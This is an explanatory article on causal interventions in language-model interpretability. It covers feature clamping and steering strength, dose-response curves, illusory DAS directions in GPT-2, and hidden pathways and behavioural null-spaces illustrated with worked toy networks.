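Clamping sets a feature to the same value on every input. If that value is k, the new state is ĥ = h + (k − z)d. Anthropic made the method well known in 2024 with Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration model whose feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was clamped to a high value. The model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

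If a feature has the values 0, 6 and 20 on three inputs, multiplying it by 15 gives 0, 90 and 300. Adding 84 instead gives 84, 90 and 104, and clamping it at 90 gives 90 each time. Multiplication has no effect where the feature is absent and overshoots where it is already strong, while clamping prevents the overshoot. If the clamped value lies within the range seen on real inputs, the feature's value is always natural, though the state as a whole may not be.

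*The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an article on steering language models towards a chosen concept, reports that clamping made the model mention the concept more often than addition did, without making its text less fluent. The best steering strength was about half the length of a typical activation at that layer, but the usable range was narrow, and it was hard to find a strength that worked across prompts. In the invented example, half the state's length is 50 units, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 9. By that standard, multipliers of 6 and 10 aren't extreme for steering. However, this finding is about how well steering works and doesn't directly show whether the network reaches its usual answers in the same way.

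Clamping and rescaling need no special equipment. The open-source library *circuit-tracer*, which implements Anthropic's approach, lets users set transcoder features to arbitrary values.

### Why a real mechanism might need a large dose

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the 6-fold increase in the synonym experiment is an "unnatural strength". The answer changed to a synonym only when the features were set to about 4 times the value they have when someone asks for one.

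One explanation is that the features capture only part of the concept. Suppose the model represents "synonym" with five features, each at 6, and a later layer adds them up to get 30. A researcher who has found only one of them must set it to −24, or −4 times its value, to bring the total to zero. To double the total to 60, the researcher must multiply that feature by 6. A total of 60 may be within the normal range, even though the feature's value is far outside its own. This works only to the extent that later layers use just the total. A layer that uses the five features separately may receive a combination that never occurs in normal operation.

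The acronym experiment fits this explanation. Suppressing a group of six features had a clear effect at −1, whereas the group with only one feature needed −5. Ameisen and colleagues note that the single feature also acts indirectly, through another group, so the number of features may not account for the whole difference.

Constrained patching can also miss part of a feature's effect. A feature may write to many layers, but the intervention changes only what it writes up to the end of the chosen range, so the early layers may need a larger change to make up for the unchanged contribution later. Other components may also become active and counteract the change, a tendency known as self-repair.

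These explanations help make sense of large doses but don't specify how large a dose should be. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of strengths "somewhat ad-hoc". They also compared how the real model and their transcoder-based copy of it responded to the same disturbance. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8. The differences built up over further layers, and the sizes diverged much more than the directions. They suspect this is because the copy keeps its normalisation factors fixed. The copy therefore predicts the direction of an intervention's effect better than it predicts how strong the intervention has to be.

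Choosing the strength by experiment gives a hypothesis more than one chance to succeed. Ameisen and colleagues also usually try several layer ranges and keep the one with the largest effect. But Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels and groupings of the features before they measured any effects, so they couldn't redefine a feature to match its result. Some of the agreement is still automatic. With attention frozen, the features that a changed feature acts on directly must respond roughly as predicted, because the calculation uses the same fixed weights. Effects further on, especially on the output, are the informative part of the test.

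Two results suggest that the effect of a strong push depends on which feature is changed and where. In the experiment with the disguised request, Lindsey and colleagues also tried early features that respond to the word "bomb" in general, but the probability of refusal never rose above 6% at any strength they tested. The more specific "make a bomb" feature could make the model refuse immediately. In an experiment on rhyming poems, they suppressed the features for the planned rhyme and added one for another word. This changed the final word of the line only when they did it at the preceding line break, where the model appears to choose the rhyme.

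In a less favourable result, activating features for unfamiliar names did not make the model refuse to say which sport Michael Jordan plays. Lindsey and colleagues generally needed strengths well above the features' values on the original prompts in this set of experiments, and infer that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also needed larger injections when they replaced Texas features with features for places that aren't US states, and suggest that the new features may "fit" the existing circuit less naturally. The need for large strengths is thus evidence that the account is incomplete, although the part it describes may still be correct.

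### A model of why steering breaks down

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a formula for what happens as steering gets stronger. They measured two quantities, preference and utility. Preference compares the probability of an answer expressing the target concept with that of a matched answer expressing the opposite. Utility is based on the probability that the model gives one of these two answers, and is meant to capture whether the model can still do the task.

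The formula rests on two assumptions. First, for inputs that the model handles well, the activations at a layer lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, called the activation manifold. Second, later layers decode a state less reliably the further it lies from that surface. Xu and colleagues represent this reliability, or validity, by a number D between 0 and 1. For a dose m,

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

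preference = (αm + β) · D(m) + b

utility = β′ · D(m) + b′

m₀ is the dose at which the steered state meets the surface, L sets how soon validity declines, and p sets how steeply. The constant α is the strength of the push towards the concept per unit of dose, and β, b, β′ and b′ set the starting levels. Positive and negative doses have their own values of m₀, L and p. Both measures are on a log-odds scale.

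For small doses near m₀, D stays close to 1, so preference rises linearly while utility barely changes. At larger doses, D falls enough to offset the stronger push, so preference levels off or falls, and utility declines.

Xu and colleagues fitted the formula to Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B on three sets of tasks. For steering vectors, it accounted for at least 93% of the variation in preference and 97% in utility. Scaling up trained changes to the models' weights produced similar curves, so the breakdown is not limited to steering, though the worst fit overall, at 83%, was for one of these weight changes.

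The good fit supports the shape of the curve more than the explanation. Xu and colleagues assume the manifold and fit the output against the dose, so the fit doesn't test whether distance from the manifold causes the decline. Each preference curve has up to nine adjustable constants, which is a lot for a smooth curve. Utility can also fall when the model switches to a sensible third answer.

Normalisation alone can produce the same formula. In the invented example, adding m units to the feature and restoring the state to length 100 multiplies every component by

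100/√(9,964 + (6 + m)²)

Apart from a constant factor, this is D(m) with L = 9,964, p = ½ and m₀ = −6. Even without a manifold, a score that depends linearly on the feature would follow the preference formula, and one that depends linearly on the other components would follow the utility formula. Separating the two explanations would require varying the state's distance from natural states while keeping its length the same.

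### Why matching no prompt is not the same as being far away

Mishra and colleagues prove that steered states almost surely do not exactly match the state produced by any prompt. Because the theorem concerns exact equality, it applies to a multiplier of 1.01 as much as to one of 15, so it does not settle whether large multipliers are unnatural. It also covers vectors computed from the model itself, such as a difference between class averages, provided that the network uses smooth activation functions and started training from random weights.

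The theorem does not establish how close the nearest natural state is. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and the theorem does not rule out that one of them produces a state very close to the steered one. Real computers also store numbers with limited precision, so adding a small enough steering vector changes nothing after rounding, and the steered state is identical to the natural one.

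A steered state that doesn't match the state produced by any prompt isn't necessarily harmful. For example, if the steering vector lies entirely in directions that later layers ignore, the output stays the same.

Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three open-weight models. They tried to recover a prompt from the steered activations token by token, and they tried prompts with many worked examples of the desired behaviour. The resulting states remained well away from the steered ones. This gives evidence of how far apart the states are, which the theorem doesn't, but only for the prompts they tried. Their main conclusion is that making a model misbehave by editing its activations doesn't show that a user could do so with text. However, the theorem only rules out a prompt producing the same internal states, and a different state may lead to the same words.

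### What a dose-response curve can show

Reporting a single successful dose leaves out most of this information. A plot of the effect over a range of doses, starting from the feature's natural values, is more useful, and it should use a continuous measure such as the logit difference. A steady effect at natural doses is evidence that the model responds to the feature in its normal range, even if the effect is too weak to change the answer. An effect that appears only at doses far above the natural range is much weaker evidence about normal operation. It doesn't rule out a natural role, because self-repair or other features with the same content could hide the effect at low doses.

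The curve can also show whether a threshold is stable. In the synonym experiment, the answer changed at about the same multiplier in English, French and Chinese, even though the features came from an English prompt. This supports the claim that the three languages use some of the same machinery, since unrelated disturbances would be less likely to take effect at the same multiplier.

Researchers also need to measure side effects at each dose. In the formula from Xu and colleagues, with invented values α = 1, L = 25 and p = 1 and every other constant in the preference formula set to zero, preference rises to 2.5 at a dose of 5 and then falls. Preference is 1.5 at doses of about 1.7 and 15, but validity is 0.9 at the smaller dose and 0.1 at the larger, so a researcher who measured only preference would miss the difference.

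Even a straight curve doesn't show which parts of the network produced it. Suppose a feature f never exceeds 30 on real inputs in either of two networks. In the first, one unit adds 0.1f to the score at every dose. In the second, that unit's contribution stops increasing at f = 30, and another unit, inactive until then, adds 0.1(f − 30) from there on. The two curves are identical. If the answer changes only when the score passes 5, f has to exceed 50, and in the second network the change then depends on a unit that no real input activates.

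## The case that unnatural states undermine claims about mechanisms

The second of those two networks contains a hidden pathway, Grant and colleagues' term for any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural states in a given context but becomes active under an intervention and affects the output. If a patch produces the predicted answer through a hidden pathway, the result shows what that pathway can do, but not how the network reaches the answer on real inputs.

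A successful patch supports a hypothesis only if success would have been less likely had the hypothesis been false. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the network uses a certain direction on real inputs. If a patch along that direction would succeed 95% of the time when the network uses it and 10% of the time when it doesn't, one success raises the probability to 90%. If hidden pathways make success 90% likely even when the network doesn't use the direction, the same result raises it only to 51%. The objection therefore holds whether or not a hidden pathway was at work in a particular experiment, as long as the patch would probably have succeeded anyway. That is a serious possibility when a method such as DAS searches thousands of dimensions for whatever produces the predicted output.

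### A direction that no input uses

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes one number, x, and computes three hidden numbers, h = (x, 0, x). Its output is y = 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output does not depend on h₁. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is zero for every input, so only h₃ carries x to the output.

Now patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that leaves out h₃ altogether. With x as the target input and x′ as the source:

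v·s − v·h = (x′ − x)/√2

ĥ = h + (v·s − v·h)v = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

y = 2 · (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′

The output is exactly what the source input would give, so a researcher testing whether v represents x would record an IIA of 100%.

The patch works because v combines two directions with different properties. Since h₁ differs between the two inputs, it determines how far the patch moves the state. The movement is along v, so it also changes h₂, which the output depends on. Makelov and colleagues call a direction causally disconnected if changing it never affects the output, as with h₁. They call a direction dormant if swapping in its values from other real inputs almost never affects the output, but some other value would change the output substantially, as with h₂. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone has no effect here.

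The same algebra applies to any layer that a matrix W reads. Let a be a disconnected direction and b a dormant one, perpendicular and both of length 1, and patch along (a + b)/√2. Because Wa = 0 and b·s = b·h, the output of the layer becomes

Wĥ = Wh + ½(a·s − a·h)Wb

The intervention has turned the difference between the inputs along a, which doesn't affect W's output, into a movement along b, which does. Mixing the directions at another angle θ replaces the ½ with cos θ sin θ, which is largest when the two directions have equal weight. A method that selects for large effects will therefore tend towards an even mixture. In the toy network, the weight of 2 on h₂ cancels the factor of ½.

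The natural states are the points (t, 0, t), which form a line. We can compare the possible patches using x = 1 and x′ = 5.

| What the researcher patches | New state | Output | Distance from the natural line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| The whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 | 2.83 |
| The direction v | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 2.45 |
| h₃ alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 2.83 |

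Copying h₁ and h₂ together has no effect, but copying only the direction v within that pair has the full effect. This mismatch is a useful warning sign in real networks, where h₁ and h₂ would correspond to one component and h₃ to a connection that bypasses it. Distance from the natural states does not help here, because the patch along v ends up closer to them than the patch of h₃, the number that carries the input.

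However, the toy network alone can't establish which of these directions is the real one. In an appendix, Makelov and colleagues redraw it with rotated axes, one of which is v. In the new coordinates, v carries the input to the output, another axis is disconnected, and the third is dormant. Patching along v then leaves the dormant axis at zero, while patching h₃ activates it. Calling v illusory therefore assumes that h₁, h₂ and h₃ are meaningful parts of the network. Makelov and colleagues accept this, but reply that a similar redrawing of a real model would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as a feed-forward layer and the residual stream. They consider the boundaries between components meaningful because interpretability research has often found that different components have different functions.

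### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task on which Zhang and Nanda had compared noise with replacement names. If a sentence mentions John twice and Mary once, the model should complete it with "Mary". Earlier work found that four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 detect whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and write that position into the residual stream at the last token. The name movers, in later layers, use it to attend to the other name and copy it.

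The feed-forward layer of layer 8 lies between these two groups, and the earlier work assigned it no significant role. It expands its input into 3,072 hidden numbers, which its output matrix W reduces to the 768 numbers of the residual stream. W must therefore ignore at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden state, three quarters of the total. These are disconnected directions, in the terms of the toy network.

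Makelov and colleagues trained a single DAS direction in these hidden activations. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names in the opening clause, to make the model prefer the repeated name. They measured success as the percentage of the logit difference between the names that the patch removed. At 100%, the average preference for the correct name is gone, and above that it has reversed. For comparison, they trained another direction in the residual stream after layer 8, which the name movers read directly. They tested both directions on names, objects, places and a sentence template that were all absent from training.

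| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answer changed to the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state of the feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in that hidden state | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of the direction that W reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part of the direction that W ignores | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
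| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one trained direction in the feed-forward layer removed nearly half of the model's preference, while copying the whole hidden state slightly increased it. The part of the direction that W ignores necessarily had no effect on its own, but removing it from the direction cut the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. This part differed much more between the two name orders than the part that W reads, so it determined how far the patch moved the state, as h₁ did in the toy network.

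We can estimate how much the ignored part contributed. The readable and ignored parts of the direction have lengths of about 0.75 and 0.65, close to the even mixture the algebra predicts. If the effect is proportional to movement along the readable part, that part's own variation accounts for 13.5% × 0.75² ≈ 7.6 of the 46.7 percentage points. The other 39 points, more than four fifths of the effect, come from differences between the prompts that the layer's output doesn't normally transmit.

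Makelov and colleagues also looked at what the layer adds to the residual stream along the direction that the name movers respond to. In normal runs, this contribution depends only weakly on the order of the names. After the patch, the dependence is strong and has the opposite sign.

Makelov and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100-dimensional subspaces, since the position of the names may occupy more than one dimension. In the feed-forward layer, the patch removed 62% of the logit difference. They then split each of the 100 basis vectors into its readable and ignored parts and patched the 200 dimensions that these parts span. This larger subspace contains the original one, so patching it copies more of the source state, but doing so removed only 17% of the logit difference. Copying the two parts separately breaks the link through which one moved the other. In the residual stream,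 the patch removed 190% before the split and 200% after it, so the split had little effect there.

The most damaging result comes from a feed-forward layer with random weights. Makelov and colleagues scaled the layer so that its outputs were similar in size to the real layer's, and fed it the model's real residual stream. They trained a DAS direction in its hidden activations, patched along that direction, and added the resulting change in its output to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than the original direction had. Finding such a direction in layer 8 is therefore weak evidence about what that layer learned in training. It mainly requires that information about name order reaches the layer and that later components use the layer's output.

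The feed-forward patch changed the final answer in only 4.2% of cases, so anyone using IIA as the score would have rejected the direction. Makelov and colleagues reply that circuits usually spread a signal over several components, so a single component would count as an important part of a circuit if patching it removed almost half of the preference. This is reasonable for the logit difference, but it makes the experiment a better example of a misleading partial effect than of a misleading near-perfect IIA.

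The residual-stream direction shows that DAS doesn't always go wrong. It kept most of its effect when Makelov and colleagues removed the part that doesn't affect the name movers. They also used gradients to compute, separately, the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention. The two directions had a cosine of 0.78, whereas two random directions would have a cosine of about 0.03. The components that write different values along the DAS direction for the two name orders are the heads in layers 7 and 8, as the earlier account of the circuit implies. These checks are better evidence than its score that the model uses the direction.

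### Why the problem could extend beyond one layer

Makelov and colleagues also tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 40 pairs of facts that the model could complete correctly, spanning eight relations. With a pair such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", they patched hidden feed-forward activations at the last token of the subject to make the first prompt produce "Rome". Patching along directions trained with DAS often did this. Patching only the readable part of a direction removed the effect, and patching the layer's whole hidden state barely changed the preference between the two answers. This pattern was stronger than in the indirect-object task.

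This has a consequence for research on where models store facts. ROME, a method for editing a fact, changes the output matrix of one feed-forward layer by adding the product of two vectors, abᵀ. Makelov and colleagues prove that any one-direction patch in that layer has a matching edit of this form, which produces the same output at the patched token. If u is the hidden state there and u′ the state from the other prompt, the edit needs

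a = ((u′ − u)·v)Wv and b·u = 1

An edit can therefore work in the same way as an illusory patch, even in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This would explain an earlier finding that ROME succeeds in layers where other methods find no trace of the fact. Makelov and colleagues also approximated actual ROME edits with a related one-direction intervention. The approximation was close in layers 20 to 35, but once they removed the part of the direction that W ignores, it raised the probability of the new answer by less than a thousandth of the possible amount. They argue that a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored in that layer. They don't object to the edits themselves, because someone editing a model is free to change how it works.

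They expect illusory directions in most feed-forward layers that lie between a component that writes a feature into the residual stream and one that reads it later. Two conditions are enough to produce such a direction, even if the layer does nothing useful for the task. First, the layer must have a hidden direction that its output matrix, W, maps onto the feature's direction in the stream. One exists whenever W can produce every possible output, as it can in GPT-2. Second, the part of the hidden state that W ignores must vary with the feature. This is likely, because the layer takes its input from the stream, and in their tests the nonlinear step mostly preserved such differences.

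By contrast, the residual stream at the last token is a bottleneck. All earlier information about that position has to pass through it, so the feature can't bypass the patched state. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend running DAS there and supporting the result with evidence other than the final output. Doing so reduces the risk but can't remove it, because the stream can still contain directions that natural inputs leave dormant.

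### Dormant pathway or cancelling signals

Another way to describe the feed-forward result is that the layer might contain two subspaces that carry the position signal but have opposite effects on the output. A whole-state patch would change both, so their effects would cancel, while a DAS patch would change only one. In the toy network, the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 behave this way. Patching from x into x′ along one raises the output by x′ − x, and patching along the other lowers it by the same amount.

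An appendix by Grant and colleagues contains an example in which the cancelling parts are both active on natural inputs. The output is

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and the sign of y determines the answer. On real inputs, h₁ and h₂ vary but are always equal, so only h₃ and h₄ affect the decision. Let the target state be (1, 1, 1, 1), with y = 1, and the source state (3, 3, −1, −1), with y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the source gives (1, 3, 1, 1), so y = −1. The patch reproduces the source's output exactly, but h₃ and h₄ haven't changed. No unit was silent before, and no coordinate has a value that it never takes naturally. Only the inequality between h₁ and h₂ is new. Grant and colleagues consider exact cancellation of this kind unlikely in practice, though it could arise if the inputs vary in few dimensions.

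Makelov and colleagues find the cancellation account implausible for GPT-2 too. It would require strong signals to cancel almost exactly in many layers between the components that write a feature and those that read it, even though circuits for specific tasks tend to involve few components. Such directions also appear in the random-weight experiment, where no cancellation has been learned. Makelov and colleagues admit that this is an argument from plausibility, since there is no agreed definition of the true mechanism to compare with. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion" and argue that the same tests would also rule out faithful directions.

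The two descriptions, however, have a similar consequence for claims about the natural mechanism. If the signals cancel on every real input, the layer makes no net contribution to the normal answer, and the patch creates one by separating them. A researcher may learn something about the layer's structure from this, but would be wrong to say that the model relies on the layer to choose between Mary and John.

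### A mean-difference patch that wakes a silent unit

The toy network and the GPT-2 experiments involve a subspace patch. Grant and colleagues show that adding a difference between class averages, which involves no search, can also activate a hidden pathway. Their network has four input coordinates and three ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. The weights and biases are

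| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The score is the sum of the three units. The network assigns a state to class A if its score is above zero, and otherwise to class B. Each class has two natural states:

A₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0) and A₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0)

B₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) and B₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1)

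For A₁, unit 1 receives 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, unit 2 receives −0.5 and unit 3 receives 1 − 1 = 0, so the score is 0.25. The A states average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the B states average (0, 0, 1, 0.5). The patch adds the difference, δ = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B state.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ = (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| A₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
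| B₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B₁ + δ = (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| B₂ + δ = (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

The patch succeeds in both cases, and both scores match scores that real A states produce. But the entire score for B₁ + δ comes from unit 3, which is inactive in all four natural states. A researcher who concluded that the patch had reproduced how the network recognises class A would be wrong about B₁.

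The problem comes from adding the same vector to every state. On average, the fourth coordinate, h₄, is 0.5 higher in B states than in A states, so δ subtracts 0.5 from it. In B₁, h₄ starts at 0, so it becomes −0.5, a value no natural state has. Unit 3 subtracts h₄, so the negative value pushes the unit above its threshold.

B₂ + δ produces more natural unit activations, because it activates only unit 1, and to the same value as A₁ does. But in A₁ the first coordinate supplies all of the 0.75 that unit 1 receives before its bias, while in B₂ + δ the first two coordinates supply 0.5 and the fourth supplies 0.25. Without the fourth coordinate, which is zero in both A states, unit 1 would be inactive. Checking which units are active would therefore flag B₁ + δ but miss the unnatural combination of inputs in B₂ + δ.

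Varying the strength of the patch also separates the two cases. B₂ starts exactly at the threshold of unit 1, so any positive multiple of δ makes it class A. B₁ doesn't change class until the multiple exceeds ⅔, and between ⅔ and 1 the change depends on unit 3 alone.

### Does projecting the state back identify the cause?

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the patched state onto the convex hull of class A, the smallest convex region containing all its natural states. If the answer then reverts to class B, they conclude that the divergence caused the original success. The answer does revert in their example, which they treat as confirmation.

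The example doesn't support that inference. With only two A states, the hull is the line segment between them:

(t, 1 − t, 1, 0), with t between 0 and 1

Both patched states have 0.5 in each of the first two coordinates and differ from the segment only in the fourth, so the nearest point on the segment to both is the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). There, unit 1 receives 0.375 + 0.125 − 0.5 = 0, unit 2 receives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and unit 3 receives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. The score is zero, so the network assigns the midpoint to class B. Projection removes both the success through unit 1 and the success through unit 3, so it can't show which of them used a hidden pathway.

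The midpoint is also the average of the two A states. The network classifies both states correctly but misclassifies their average, because unit 1 responds only when t is above 0.5 and unit 2 only when t is below 0.5. Every other point on the segment gets a positive score, but projection happens to move both patched states to the midpoint. The network may therefore lose the answer because of a gap between the two natural mechanisms for class A, not because projection removed an unnatural one.

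Changing unit 2's bias slightly, from −0.5 to −0.4, would reverse the test's result. All four natural states would keep their classes, but the midpoint would score 0.1 and belong to class A, so both interventions would still succeed after projection. Unit 3 would still supply 0.5 of the 0.6 points that B₁ + δ scores, so the test would miss a hidden pathway that was just as active as before.

Grant and colleagues also mention projecting onto a local fit to the natural A states. With these two states, the fit is the line through them, so the projection gives the same midpoint. As a control for a projection test, the researcher should first confirm that the network treats the projected states as members of the intended class, and should apply the same projection to states whose mechanism is known. Otherwise, the test may measure how the network responds to averages.

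### When the damage appears only in another context

A patch that gives the right answer in every test can still change the network's behaviour in untested contexts. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. Formally, it is a change to the network's internal state that leaves the output the same in every context of a set C₁, but not in every context of a larger set C. In a language model, the context could be the rest of the prompt.

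To illustrate it, they add a final layer to the ReLU network, with scores for classes A, B and C. It also receives a number c from the context:

A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

B = 0.25

C = unit 3 + c − 1

They write this with a fourth hidden coordinate that is always zero until the context adds c to it. In matrix form, that gives

ŷ = W′(u + (0, 0, 0, c)) + b′

where u contains the three units followed by a zero, the rows of W′ are (1, 1, 0.5, 0), (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and b′ = (0, 0.25, −1). The network chooses the class with the highest score, and the earliest of them if there is a tie.

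Unit 3 now adds to A at half strength, which helps the patch succeed, and to C at full strength. As long as c is small, C stays below A and the effect on C is invisible.

| State | A score | B score | C score | The network chooses C when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B₁ + δ | 0.25 | 0.25 | c − 0.5 | c > 0.75 |
| B₂ + δ | 0.25 | 0.25 | c − 1 | c > 1.25 |
| A₁ | 0.25 | 0.25 | c − 1 | c > 1.25 |
| A₂ | 0.5 | 0.25 | c − 1 | c > 1.5 |
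| B₁ or B₂ | 0 | 0.25 | c − 1 | c > 1.25 |

With the matrices Grant and colleagues give, no natural state leads to class C until c exceeds 1.25. They put the natural limit at 1, where the C score becomes positive, but C must also outscore the other classes, one of which always scores at least 0.25. The patch therefore changes the behaviour over the range 0.75 to 1.25, which is twice as wide as the 0.75 to 1 they describe.

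At c = 0.5, the patched B₁ gives the intended answer, A. At c = 1, it gives C, while both real A states still give A. An experiment that tested only contexts below 0.75 would give an IIA of 100% and miss the problem. The patched B₂ doesn't have this problem, since it leaves unit 3 silent and switches at the same value as A₁.

The patch changes the output from B to A, as intended. Under the formal definition, the change that doesn't affect the output is the difference between the patched state and the natural A state it is supposed to imitate. Replacing A₁ with B₁ + δ leaves the answer at A for every c up to 0.75, then changes it between 0.75 and 1.25.

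A hidden pathway can therefore undermine a claim by producing the right answer for the wrong reason in the contexts tested, or by making the conclusion fail in contexts not tested. Testing more prompts helps with the second problem only if they include the contexts in which the pathway matters. Grant and colleagues point out that nobody can test every context. They recommend testing whether an intervention's effect depends on context, and reporting any divergence outside the directions that have no effect on later layers.

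### Possibility and frequency

In these networks, a patch gives the predicted answer even though the network doesn't normally use the patched direction. The constructions therefore prove that a perfect IIA is not enough to show that a network normally uses a mechanism, even when every patched score looks normal. They don't show that many successful patches are misleading.

Grant and colleagues chose their weights by hand, and training may rarely produce a unit that is silent on all relevant inputs but pushes the output in just the right direction. A random silent unit would be as likely to oppose the predicted answer as to support it. The GPT-2 experiments are stronger evidence because they use a real model and task, but Makelov and colleagues chose the site they tested because earlier work had found it unimportant. Their geometric argument suggests that illusory directions are common in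 feed-forward layers. How often researchers mistake one for a mechanism also depends on the site they choose, how they find the direction and what other evidence they collect.

Liu and Chen, who plant hidden pathways in language models, likewise stress that such constructions don't show how often these pathways arise naturally. They found almost no sign of them in most of the unmodified models they examined, though their check misses some kinds.

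Hidden pathways are also hard to count because whether a pathway is hidden depends on which inputs are considered, as does whether a state is natural. Unit 3 is inactive on the four states in the example, but an input that produced (1, 1, 1, 0) would activate it naturally. Tanyel and Ayvaz similarly leave open whether any real input can activate the routes they find in language models. If one can, the route was latent in the network; otherwise, it exists only under the intervention. Either way, a patch that uses unit 3 gives the wrong account of how the network classifies the original four states, but if a real input can activate the unit, the patch may still show how the network treats other inputs.

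## The case that divergence is often harmless or informative

A state can lie far outside the natural distribution and still be harmless. If later layers don't respond to whatever makes it unnatural, they compute the same result as they would from a natural state, and the distance between the two states has no bearing on the mechanism. Grant and colleagues, who built the ReLU network with the silent unit, also make this point. Wu and colleagues go further, arguing that even the GPT-2 directions Makelov and colleagues call illusory are genuine discoveries.

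### Changes that later layers ignore

When a layer multiplies a state h by a matrix W, some changes to h make no difference to the product. They form the null-space of W:

N(W) = {v : Wv = 0}

If v is in the null space of W, then W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh, so everything after the multiplication stays the same. A patch could push a hidden state a thousand units along v, making its nearest-neighbour distance enormous, without changing the next layer's input.

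Grant and colleagues extend the idea from a matrix to any function ψ and any set of states X:

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

This is the behavioural null-space. ψ usually stands for everything the network computes from the patched layer to the output. To apply the definition to a patch, a researcher can set v to the difference between the patched state and the natural state it is meant to imitate.

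The general version gives weaker guarantees than the matrix version. If adding a vector to a matrix's input leaves the output unchanged, so does adding any multiple of that vector. This can fail for a ReLU unit that outputs h − 5 when that is positive and zero otherwise. If natural values of h run from 0 to 3, adding 2 never affects the output, since h reaches 5 at most, but adding 4 can raise h to 7 and the output to 2. A steering vector may therefore be harmless at one strength and harmful at twice that strength. Whether a change is harmless also depends on which output is measured, because a change that leaves the top answer the same may still alter the logit difference.

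A change can also be null for a whole computation while affecting its parts. The three-number network from the previous section, with h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h₂ + h₃, is an example. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from x′ = 5 into x = 1 gave the state (3, 2, 1), and the natural state with the same output is (5, 0, 5). They differ by (−2, 2, −4), which changes the output by 2 × 2 − 4 = 0. The divergence lies in the null-space of the output weights, so by this standard the patch that Makelov and colleagues call illusory is harmless.

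The divergence is harmless for a claim about how the output depends on the hidden state as a whole. But the natural run computes 5 as 2 × 0 + 5, while the patched run computes it as 2 × 2 + 1, so a researcher who concluded that h₂ normally carries part of the signal would be wrong. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that v can be harmless to a matrix multiplication and still mislead someone about the individual products within it, or about a layer partway through ψ.

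For a single state and context, calling the divergence null only repeats that the output was right. The definition adds information only when the same change is null across many states and contexts. A researcher who has tested only a few contexts therefore can't rule out a dormant behavioural change.

### A variable that matters only through its sign

Grant and colleagues illustrate harmless divergence with two variables, a and b, that vary together on natural inputs. The network uses both, but it uses only the sign of b. (Their printed condition omits the proviso that everything else stays the same, without which a could not affect the output at all.)

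Suppose the output is a when b is positive and −a when b is negative. The natural states (a, b) are (1, 1), (1, −1), (4, 4) and (4, −4). We patch b into the target state (4, 4).

| Source | Patched state | Output | Natural state with the same a and the same sign of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 1) | 4 | (4, 4), output 4 |
| (1, −1) | (4, −1) | −4 | (4, −4), output −4 |

Neither patched state occurs naturally, and each is 3 units from the nearest state that does. Both still give the right output because the network takes the sign of b, as it would on a real input. A researcher who concludes that b determines the sign of the answer is correct, but a distance measure would have wrongly flagged both states as misleading.

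The same can happen in a classifier. If the natural states of a class form a tilted cluster, patching one coordinate scatters them outside the cluster, but they may all stay within the region the network assigns to that class.

The conclusion assumes that nothing in the network depends on the size of b. Suppose the network also has a unit that becomes active when a exceeds the size of b by more than 2. This unit is inactive on all four natural states and active on both patched ones. If it affects the answer only in some contexts, the patch could change the answer in contexts the researcher hasn't tested. One way to check is to vary the size of b in as many contexts as possible, while holding a and the sign of b fixed. This creates unnatural states on purpose, and Grant and colleagues point out that a researcher may want to do so to confirm that a direction has no effect.

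### One patch, several claims

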